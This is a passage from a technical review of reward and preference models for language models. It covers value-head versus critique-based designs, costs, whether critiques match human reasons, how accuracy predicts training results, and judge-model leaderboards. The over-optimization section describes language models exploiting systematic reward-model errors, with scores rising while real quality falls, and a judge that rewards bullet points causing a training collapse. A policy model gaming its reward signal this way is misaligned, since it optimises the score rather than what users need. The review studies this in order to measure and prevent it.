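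The gap between smaller and larger models was also wider for the critique-based design than for the value-head design in one comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested many preference models on seven benchmarks. The best value-head model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%, and one with 70 billion averaged 71.8%. The team's own critique-based models averaged 63.4% with 7 billion parameters and 73.0% with 32 billion. (The paper gives 64.8% for the smaller one, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) These models differ in base model and training data, so the figures don't show that size alone caused the difference. The smaller critique-based model also had a weak base model, which averaged 52.1% as a judge before the team trained it.

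### The base model and the amount of data

A matched experiment by Huang and colleagues also shows how much the choice of base model matters. They trained both designs from two base models on legal pairs that GPT-5.2 had labelled using reference answers.

| Legal preference model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, no training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Value-head, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
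| Value-head, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Critique-based, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Critique-based, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Judge model given the reference answer, no training | 82.3% | 71.1% |

When trained on all 39,000 pairs, the critique-based model scored 6 points higher than the value-head model with Qwen3-8B as the base model, and 2 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B was already a fairly good judge. A critique-based model keeps that ability, whereas a value-head model has to learn to score from the training pairs. Qwen2.5-7B was a poor judge, so it had much less ability to keep.

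A value-head model can match a critique-based model if it is trained on much more data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a value-head model, scored 78.1% on the legal test after training on 26 million general pairs. The critique-based model, also built on Qwen3-8B, reached about the same accuracy with 39,000 legal pairs. This is a strong argument for critiques when a developer has little data and a capable base model. However, giving Qwen3-8B the reference answer without further training worked better than either kind of training, so that approach is worth trying first when reference answers are available.

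A value-head model trained on a moderate amount of data, about 20,000 votes on websites from the site's own users, overtook two recent judge models that had not seen those votes. The votes record a particular group's taste, which a general model has no obvious way to work out by reasoning. The legal labels, by contrast, depend mostly on whether an answer is right, which a model can often check using its existing knowledge.

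### Unfamiliar tasks

Hong and colleagues' results only partly support the claim, often made, that critique-based models cope better than value-head models with tasks unlike their training data. Think-RM's lead over the value-head model was 6.0 points on held-out pairs from the training source, 1.4 on the related HelpSteer3, 8.3 on RewardBench and 6.8 on RM-Bench. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain these leads, because the lead should then have been larger on HelpSteer3 than on the held-out pairs. Differences in task type fit the results better, because RewardBench and RM-Bench contain many questions with answers that a model can check.

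Safety is a clearer case of a shift from the training data. The HelpSteer2 pairs contain no unsafe content, so the value-head model had no examples in which refusing a dangerous request was the better response. Think-RM, whose instructions list safety among the criteria, scored 10 points higher than the value-head model on RewardBench's safety pairs. A developer can add a criterion to a critique-based model's instructions in a sentence, whereas the usual value-head model needs new training pairs. But the gap almost disappeared with a larger base model in the *HelpSteer2-Preference* experiment, where the 70-billion-parameter value-head model scored 90.5% on the same safety pairs and the model that wrote justifications scored 90.9%.

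*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* finds that value-head models do better on RM-Bench's easy pairs and critique-based models do better on its hard ones. Style favours the correct response in the easy pairs and the wrong one in the hard pairs, so a value-head model's bias toward headings and detail could produce this pattern even if the underlying questions are equally difficult.

### What the extra accuracy costs

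Wang and colleagues estimate that a value-head score takes as much computation as generating one token, while a written justification takes hundreds of tokens. Think-RM generated an average of 1,125 tokens per pair on HelpSteer3 and 1,799 on RM-Bench. Its 1.4-point gain on HelpSteer3 therefore required roughly a thousand times as much output, and nearly all of that output was wasted outside the code domain.

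The best published timings for a single model that can judge either immediately or after reasoning come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. With an 8-billion-parameter base, an immediate verdict took 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one took 27 seconds. At those speeds, judging 100,000 pairs one at a time would take a little over three hours with immediate verdicts and about 31 days with reasoned ones. Developers process many pairs at once, which shortens both times, but the difference is still large enough to rule out long critiques for some uses.

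Combining repeated critiques helps little. Ankner and colleagues averaged the scores from 16 critiques and gained at most 0.70 points on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. Even there, the only consistent gains came on responses of one or two sentences. The other categories did not improve, and neither did best-of-n selection. Hong and colleagues took a majority vote over 16 short critiques, which raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 72.0% to 72.2% and used 6,529 tokens per pair. Think-RM did better with a single chain of reasoning that used about a sixth as many tokens. A model that misinterprets a problem will probably repeat the mistake in most of its 16 critiques, while a longer chain of reasoning gives it a chance to detect the mistake.

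### Reasoning only when needed

If critiques help on only some pairs, a system can save most of the compute by generating them only for those pairs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* trains one model to judge with or without written reasoning. In fast mode, the model's first token is its choice between A and B. This takes about as little compute as a value-head model, but unlike a value-head model, it processes the two responses together, so their order could affect the choice. In slow mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

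The system starts in fast mode and checks the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens. It switches to slow mode if A and B have similar probabilities and irrelevant tokens also have noticeable probability. The table compares the versions built on Qwen3-8B with the Skywork value-head model built on the same base. People verified the RewardBench pairs, while labels in RM-Bench and JudgeBench depend mostly on correctness.

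| Model | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Fast mode only | 20,000 | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Slow mode only | 20,000 | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Combined | 20,000 | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% |

The combined system was as accurate as slow mode on average and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The saving was modest because the system settled only 39% of cases in fast mode. The system cut the average time per case by 44% on RewardBench but by less than 10% on JudgeBench, where the model was seldom confident enough to stop early. The value-head model was slightly better than the combined system on two of the three benchmarks and used a small fraction of the compute to run, though it needed over a thousand times as many training pairs.

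On JudgeBench, slow mode corrected 25.7% of all verdicts but spoiled another 18.1% that fast mode had got right. A system that always chose the correct mode would score 90.3%, which the paper treats as room for improvement. But two judges with the same error rates and independent errors would have nearly the same ceiling. Fast mode was wrong on 35.4% of cases in this comparison and slow mode on 27.9%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9.9%, close to the observed 9.7%. Even two coin tosses would have a ceiling of 75%, since at least one would be right three times in four. The high ceiling therefore doesn't show that each mode is good at recognizable kinds of case, which a system would need in order to choose between them.

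### Whether critiques give people's reasons

Accuracy measures only the final choice. Critiques have other uses, such as helping a person check a verdict or a language model revise its answer. These uses depend on the reasons being right, but a model can pick the better response for a bad reason.

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, which includes critiques written by people. A language model extracts the main arguments from the human critique and from the model's critique, leaving out minor complaints. It then matches the two lists and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's arguments that match (precision) with the share of the human arguments that the model found (recall):

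$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a person gives two main reasons and a model gives three. If two of the reasons match, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If only one matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. When the team used this score in training, a critique had to score above 0.5 to count as sound.

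When a model made the same choice as people, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. The paper gives the range as 20 to 30%, which is too low for two of these three models. On mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the same models almost never reached a right answer through invalid reasoning.

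In one of the paper's examples, the model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and chose the first for its clearer structure. The human critic also preferred the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors. Someone who relied on the model's critique to revise the second answer would reorganize it and leave the errors in.

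These rates probably overstate how often the reasons are bad. A critique can make a sound point that the annotator did not mention, which this method would count as a mismatch. People who prefer the same response may also disagree about why, and the study does not report how often two people's critiques match. Without that figure, it is hard to say how far 26% is from the best a model could do.

The matching is fairly accurate on a small sample. On 49 critiques that the team had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 45 when it matched them against human critiques, but on only 36 when it judged them directly. GPT-5-mini, the cheaper model used in training, got 42 right by matching and 24 by judging directly. A language model evidently needs the human critique as a guide to which faults matter.

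### Training on human critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues then used the matches as a training signal. A model received a reward for choosing the labelled response, and a bonus if its critique matched the human one. It received nothing for a wrong choice, even if its critique matched. Most preference data have no human critiques, so the team trained a second model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the first model's critiques changed.

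Across the seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. The bonus changed the critiques more than the accuracy. The model without the bonus relied on general words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the version with it more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". The version with the bonus also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without it.

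A revision experiment gives better evidence that the critiques improved, because variety alone doesn't make a critique useful. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite responses using only the changes the critiques called for. When the critiques came from the model trained with the bonus, 87.2% of the rewritten answers to a set of programming problems passed the automatic tests, compared with 82.3% for the model trained without it. On mathematics the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

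An F1 score reduces a critique to one number, which doesn't tell the model what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, keep more of the detail. A language model converts each human critique into a list of key points that a good critique of those two responses should cover. A second model then marks each point as covered correctly, missing or misstated. If *m* points are correct, *u* are missing and *e* are misstated, the score is

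$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If the list has five points and a critique covers three of them correctly, it scores 6/8 (0.75) if it omits the other two and 6/10 (0.6) if it gets them wrong. The formula therefore penalizes errors more than omissions, which is sensible if people are going to rely on the critique. However, it counts only points on the list, so a critique can add irrelevant or false claims about other matters without lowering its score. Extra arguments do lower the F1 score that Wang, Wang and colleagues use.

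The list also helps when every attempt at a pair ends in the wrong choice. GRPO gets no training signal from such a pair because all the attempts earn the same reward. Li and colleagues therefore pick one failed attempt and have the model try again after showing it which points it missed or misstated, without revealing which response people chose. If the new attempt reaches the human choice, it replaces the failed one in training.

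EnGRICH used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preferred response. Li and colleagues report that, on seven benchmarks and with two base models, it was more accurate than both training on choices alone and their version of the method by Wang, Wang and colleagues. For the 48,000 pairs, a model trained on the human critiques writes the list of key points. Further training on those pairs rewards lists under which critiques ending in the right choice score higher than critiques ending in the wrong one. This keeps the lists useful for predicting preferences, but four-fifths of the data has no human critiques to check whether the lists contain the reasons people would have given.

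## Whether agreement predicts the quality of models trained on the scores

A preference model can agree well with human choices and still give poor results when used for training. To test how well agreement predicts those results, researchers train a language model with each of several preference models and compare the resulting language models. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments cover fewer than 20 preference models, and most use another model or an automatic check to judge the results.

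### Nine preference models and 12,190 votes

People judged the trained models in an experiment that Frick and colleagues ran in September 2024. The team took 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena, and sampled 16 responses to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nine preference models scored all 128,000 responses. For each prompt and preference model, the team used the top-scoring response as the chosen one and the response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. Direct preference optimization on these pairs produced nine language models that differed only in which preference model labelled their training data. Arena visitors voted on these language models' answers over six days.

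| Preference model | Accuracy on Arena votes | Spearman's rho for the order of 20 language models | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
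| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The original Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine preference models brought no improvement. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 44-point gap between the top and bottom models means that people would prefer the top model's answer about 56% of the time.

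Pairwise accuracy predicted the Arena scores best of the measures that the team computed on human votes. The paper's main correlation is 0.77, although the overall accuracies in the table give 0.71. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau for the order of the 20 language models barely predicted the scores. The Gemma-based Skywork model ordered the language models better than the other eight preference models did, but it had the lowest pairwise accuracy, and the model trained on its scores did no better than before training.

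Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts better because it tests every pair separately, while a ranking of language models averages over many judgments. Errors that cancel out in an average still put wrong labels into the training data. The training pairs also came from a single language model, so knowing which language models are generally better did not help.

The team also tried summarizing each preference model by its accuracy in its weaker categories, such as coding or mathematics, instead of by an average. This raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80, a difference far too small to mean much with nine models. They argue that a language model can exploit any subject in which the preference model is weak. That is plausible for reinforcement learning, but here the training responses all came from the original Llama model, which had no opportunity to adapt to those weaknesses.

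With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which four of the study's authors helped build. Without those two models, the correlation of 0.71 in the table drops to 0.28. The two InternLM2 models differ by only one percentage point in accuracy, but the language models trained with them ended up 31 Arena points apart.

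The experiment used direct preference optimization, which relied only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether their size matters. Frick and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning, in which the language model keeps producing new responses for the preference model to score, may have different requirements.

### Ten models trained on flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues avoided the cost of human votes by using a preference model in place of people. They trained ten value-head models on the same data, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten took a turn as the reference while the other nine acted as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the team measured how much of the possible improvement the imperfect model delivered:

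$$\text{share of improvement} = \frac{\text{result with the imperfect model} - \text{starting point}}{\text{result with the reference model} - \text{starting point}}$$

If the reference model gives the language model's responses an average score of 2 before training, 6 after training on the reference model and 5 after training on the imperfect model, then training on the imperfect model achieves 3/4 of the improvement that training on the reference model does.

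Accuracy on RewardBench pairs, labelled by the reference model, correlated with this share in both best-of-n selection (Spearman's rho of 0.75) and reinforcement learning (0.61). Best-of-n selection only picks among responses the language model already writes, while reinforcement learning moves the model toward new ones, on which the preference model may be less reliable. With either method, preference models of similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

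These correlations are probably higher than a developer would find among real preference models. The ten models differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained, whereas public models also differ in their biases, base models and training data. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent tests would.

The choice of test pairs also affected the predictions. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted the results of best-of-n selection, while accuracy on pairs of an excellent and a middling response best predicted those of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward responses that score highest, so the preference model has to be accurate near the top of the range.

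Measuring accuracy on pairs from the same subject as the downstream task helped predict only best-of-n results. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with reinforcement learning results in mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during training.

### More responses per prompt

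Wen and colleagues also compared tests with two and five responses per prompt.

| Test | Correlation with best-of-n results | Correlation with reinforcement learning results |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses, pairwise accuracy | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Five responses, pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Five responses, best of the measures tried | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Five responses, expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

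Using five responses per prompt raised the correlations only slightly but made them steadier. For best-of-n selection, the reported spread in the correlation for pairwise accuracy shrank from 0.039 to 0.015. This is partly because longer lists yield more pairs per response. With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

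However, people have to judge those extra pairs. The team therefore fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes. Within that limit, a few more responses per prompt still improved predictions for best-of-n selection but had no significant benefit for reinforcement learning.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests preference models on lists as well as pairs. On a list, a model must score one winning response above every losing one. GPT-4o and Eurus-RM-7B were almost equal on the helpfulness pairs, with 81.5% and 81.8% correct, but Eurus-RM-7B did better on the lists, with 67.9% correct against 63.9%. *RMB* scores correlated with best-of-n results on outside benchmarks more strongly than RewardBench scores did, and the lists predicted those results better than the pairs. GPT-4 supplied the labels, which in a sample matched human choices on 75.4%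 of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

### Selection and training with RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* tested both uses with real preference models. For selection, 113 models each picked the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Automatic checks measured the quality of the picks on most of the tests. The preference models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Scores in the factuality domain predicted the overall results best.

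The 113 models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing between two good models. *PRMB* used preference models to select counselling responses and compared their results with their benchmark ranks. Spearman's rho was 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for *PRMB*'s own test. The paper scored the selected responses by their similarity to a reference counsellor's text, which is a weak substitute for people's opinions of the advice. The reported p-values imply that it tested only nine preference models, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.70 is negligible.

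*RewardBench 2* used 17 preference models in reinforcement learning, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained by direct preference optimization averaged 60.3. Reinforcement learning with preference models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark also raised the average to about 60.3, so a higher benchmark score made little difference above roughly 50.

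That result held only when the preference model and the language model had similar origins. Performance dropped sharply when the preference model started from a different model than the language model did, or when its training prompts came from a different source. Some of the highest-scoring preference models produced hardly any improvement. The mismatch could be small, since some of the mismatched models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its original base model with Tulu 3 8B. Changing the penalty for drifting from the starting model did not close the gap.

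The team therefore advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring preference model to their own language model, instead of downloading the finished preference model. The advice is sensible, but it means a public leaderboard is much less useful for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n selection.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether preference models can follow individual users' preferences, found that its ranking of preference models correlated weakly with best-of-n results (Spearman's rho of 0.26) and reinforcement learning results (0.37). For two other personalized benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The same rankings had an NDCG above 0.9, but NDCG is high even for mediocre orderings. The reported rho values are consistent with a ranking of six models, which is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.37 from zero.

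### Score variance

Accuracy can fail to predict training results partly because it ignores the gaps between scores. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the language model's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If all the responses the model is likely to write get nearly the same score, the model has little to learn from. Some developers therefore choose prompts by how much the scores of the responses vary, as *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes.

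Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this effect mathematically. Their key quantity is the variance of the scores over the responses that the language model is likely to write, which equals half the average squared gap between two such responses:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two responses that the language model samples independently for the same prompt.

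Suppose a language model writes four responses equally often, and two preference models both rank them correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. One gives scores of 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, with a variance of 0.45. The other gives 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, because it gives low scores only to gibberish that the language model never writes. Its variance is 0.000125, 3,600 times smaller.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In this example, the second model's variance is 3,600 times smaller, so its lower bound is about 15 times longer if everything else is equal. Multiplying all of its scores by a constant greater than 1 would increase the variance, so the team puts preference models on a common scale before comparing them. This rescaling doesn't raise the second model's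 variance much if the gap between its scores for gibberish and for sensible text takes up most of its range.

They also prove that a perfectly accurate preference model can train a language model arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. For example, suppose there are 100 possible responses and a preference model gives the best one a very high score but ranks the other 99 in reverse order. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs right, or 2%, but still directs training toward the best response. The proof assumes a simplified language model that can adjust the probability of each response separately. In experiments with real language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a less accurate preference model sometimes worked better than training on the reference scores.

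*MMR1* (2025) proves, conversely, that the expected improvement from training on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the variance of its scores. Variance cannot replace accuracy, however, because a preference model that assigned scores at random could also produce high variance.

Variance also depends on the language model. A preference model may give widely different scores to one language model's responses but nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues conclude that no preference model is best for every language model. This dependence might explain part of the drop in *RewardBench 2*'s mismatched runs, although a preference model's scores could also be less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

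### Over-optimization

Large score gaps speed up training, but they do harm if the scores are wrong. Over-optimization occurs when a language model's scores keep rising while the real quality of its responses stalls or falls.

Wen and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which each score is the response's true quality plus independent random noise. The highest-scoring response then tends to be one with lucky noise as well as good quality. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_z, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

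$$\text{real share} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

Pairwise accuracy depends on the same two numbers. Wen and colleagues calculated the relation numerically, but it also has a short exact form:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_z}\right)$$

| Pairwise accuracy | Real share of a high score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
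| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

With 75% accuracy, a response that scores 4 points above average is really 2 points better than average. In this case, choosing from more responses keeps improving the average quality of the pick, but more slowly than the scores suggest.

The experiments did not always follow this pattern. Stronger selection rarely reduced quality when the reference was the model trained on unflipped labels. But when the reference was a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, quality fell for nearly all the other preference models as the number of candidates grew, even though their accuracies were similar to those in the first case. Independent noise can't explain this fall, so some of the errors must have been systematic.

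A rare systematic error can make the selected responses worse without much effect on accuracy. Suppose 1% of responses contain a serious flaw, and a preference model always scores those responses highest. Only about 2% of random pairs include exactly one flawed response, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. But a developer who picks the highest-scoring response will pick a flawed one 15% of the time from 16 responses, and 63% of the time from 100. Frick and colleagues saw a similar decline on a set of programming problems, where automatic tests checked the answers. With many of the preference models, the selected programs got worse as the number of candidates rose toward 32.

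Reinforcement learning can make this worse by teaching the language model to produce the flaw more often. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the problem. Wen and colleagues used no such penalty, which may have weakened the link between accuracy and their reinforcement learning results.

### Newer training experiments

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 public preference models and repeated every run three times. Another preference model, ArmoRM, supplied both the reference labels and the measure of improvement. The Spearman correlation between pairwise accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 for all four language models, and in some cases negative. The team saw similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when a GPT model judged the results. These correlations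 are well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found, probably because the 13 models differ in much more than the amount of noise in their labels.

Part of the problem is that accuracy treats every error as equally harmful, when some errors can speed up training. In one simulation, the best response had a quality of 1, a mediocre response had 0.8, and all the others had −1. When the language model was trained on these true values, it first moved toward the mediocre response, which came up more often than the best one, and progress then stalled. When the preference model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the language model moved directly to the best one.

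The team found a similar result with a real language model and automatic checks. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, one of which the model already met far more often than the other. The model sometimes learned only the easier constraint when it got half credit for meeting one, but it could learn both when it got credit only for meeting both.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure. Suppose the language model's responses to a prompt have an average score of 5, and a preference model gives the better of two test responses a 3 and the worse one a 4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. The adjusted version ignores it because both responses score below average, so training will generally discourage both. This version usually predicted the results better, but it too stayed below 0.4.

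*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between two models that write out their judgments. Qwen3-14B and the critique-based RRM-32B scored less than a percentage point apart on HelpSteer3, on pairs from RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human votes. The team then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with each one as the judge. Qwen3-8B's scores from the judge rose in both cases, but its results on outside tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

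When RRM-32B chose correctly on HelpSteer3 pairs, its reasons did not match the reference reasons 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference reasons, partly from human reviews, and assessed whether the two judges' reasons matched them. In the paper's illustration, a judge chooses a sympathetic reply because of its bullet points. In training, such a judge would reward bullet points whether or not the reply was sympathetic.

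Lai and colleagues report that accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the training results, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs with both the right choice and matching reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. This gap depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the six other judges whose results the paper lists, the correlations from the published figures are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. So accuracy predicted the results of normal training runs reasonably well, but it did not predict the collapse.

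The team also trained judges to give matching reasons and compared them with judges trained only to make the right choice. At 14 billion parameters, the two judges were 76.3% and 75.5% accurate on HelpSteer3, respectively, and the language models trained with them averaged 61.7 and 59.4 on eight outside tests. At 8 billion parameters, training on choices alone raised a judge's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the language model trained with it averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 with the untrained judge.

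## Model-made rankings of whole systems

In training, each wrong verdict can teach a language model something wrong. A leaderboard uses only averages over many verdicts, so a judge model that disagrees with people on one pair in three can still rank language models in almost the same order as people do. Whether it does depends mostly on which pairs it gets wrong.

### Averaging and bias

Suppose people prefer system A's response to system B's on 60% of prompts. A judge model agrees with them 67% of the time, and its errors are independent and equally likely whichever system people chose. It picks A on 67% of the prompts where people preferred A and on 33% of the rest:

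$$0.6 \times 0.67 + 0.4 \times 0.33 = 0.534$$

More generally, if people prefer A on a share *w* of prompts and the judge's agreement rate is *a*, then

$$\text{A's win rate with the judge} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Errors of this kind move A closer to 50%, here from 10 points above it to 3.4, but they can't reverse the expected order as long as the judge does better than guessing.

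B can still come first by chance in a small sample. With 1,000 comparisons, the judge's win rate for A has a standard error of 1.6 points, so with a margin of 3.4 points, A comes first about 98% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 points, and A comes first only about 75% of the time. Human votes would put A first 98% of the time with about 100 comparisons, so this judge needs roughly nine times as many.

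Now suppose the judge also likes B's style, which lowers A's win rate by 5 points to 48.4%.

| Comparisons | Even-handed judge puts A first | Biased judge puts A first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 16% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

More data makes the even-handed judge's ranking more reliable, but it makes the biased judge more likely to rank the systems in the wrong order. The biased judge's agreement with humans could still be 67%, because moving 2.5 of its errors per 100 prompts from B's wins to A's is enough to cause this bias without changing the total number of errors.

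A bias also does more harm when the systems are close. With this judge, a 5-point bias reverses the order of any two systems unless people prefer the better one at least 65% of the time.

### Similar accuracy, different rankings

Both effects appear in the 2024 tests by Frick and colleagues, who compared judge models' rankings of 20 language models with a ranking from human votes. They gave each judge the instructions from one of two automatic leaderboards, AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the number of pairs in the wrong order can be calculated from Kendall's tau.

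| Judge model | Instructions | Accuracy on votes | Spearman's rho | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | Arena-Hard | 65.7% | 0.97 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena-Hard | 67.3% | 0.97 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (001) | Arena-Hard | 62.6% | 0.94 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 0.85 | 27 |

The judges in the top and bottom rows differ by less than half a percentage point in accuracy, but the bottom one put three times as many pairs in the wrong order. Each language model appears in about 1,600 of the votes, enough for most random errors to cancel out, so the extra mistakes probably come from errors that favoured some language models over others. Changing only the instructions lowered Claude's accuracy by 2 points and more than doubled its number of misordered pairs.

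### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and JuStRank

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model to compare each system's answers with those of a single reference system. According to *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the main justification for these benchmarks was that their rankings correlated with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, with a Spearman's rho of around 0.95. Developers then used these leaderboards to test new training methods.

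Gao and colleagues examined the choices that go into such a leaderboard separately. They ranked 18 systems with 12 judge models and compared the rankings with Arena ratings. The table shows Spearman's rho for two of the judges on AlpacaEval's prompts.

| What the judge did | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the better of two responses | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Compared two responses on a five-point scale | 0.50 | 0.66 |
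| Scored each response, with scores averaged | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Scored each response, with scores turned into wins and losses | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Llama's average scores worked badly because it gave most responses nearly the same score. Comparing the scores of two responses to the same prompt and counting which was higher preserved small differences that averaging over all prompts had hidden. The five-point scale that Arena-Hard uses did worse than a simple choice between two responses in almost every case.

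Arena-Hard's prompts usually produced rankings closer to the human one than AlpacaEval's prompts did. Gao and colleagues write that this was always the case, but their results include exceptions. For example, when Llama scored each response separately and the team converted the scores into wins, rho was 0.88 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.72 on Arena-Hard's.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was a larger test of how well judges rank systems. Eight trained preference models, and ten general models that were each prompted in four ways, scored 63 systems' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The reference ranking came from Arena visitors' votes on different but similar prompts.

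The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B using five verbal grades from "very bad" to "very good", had a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so it put about one pair of systems in twelve in the wrong order. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a preference model with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. The prompting method mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Comparing answers with a reference system's answers generally worked less well than scoring each answer separately. This seems to contradict the case for direct comparison, but those comparisons used a five-point scale, which also did badly for Gao and colleagues.

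Gera and colleagues also measured each judge's bias towards each system, defined as the average difference between the judge's win rates and people's:

$$\text{bias towards } A = \text{average over opponents } B \text{ of } \left[\text{judge's win rate}(A, B) - \text{human win rate}(A, B)\right]$$

Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many put it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but the judges' median rank for it was 38th. Judges whose biases varied more between systems produced worse rankings, with a correlation of −0.56.

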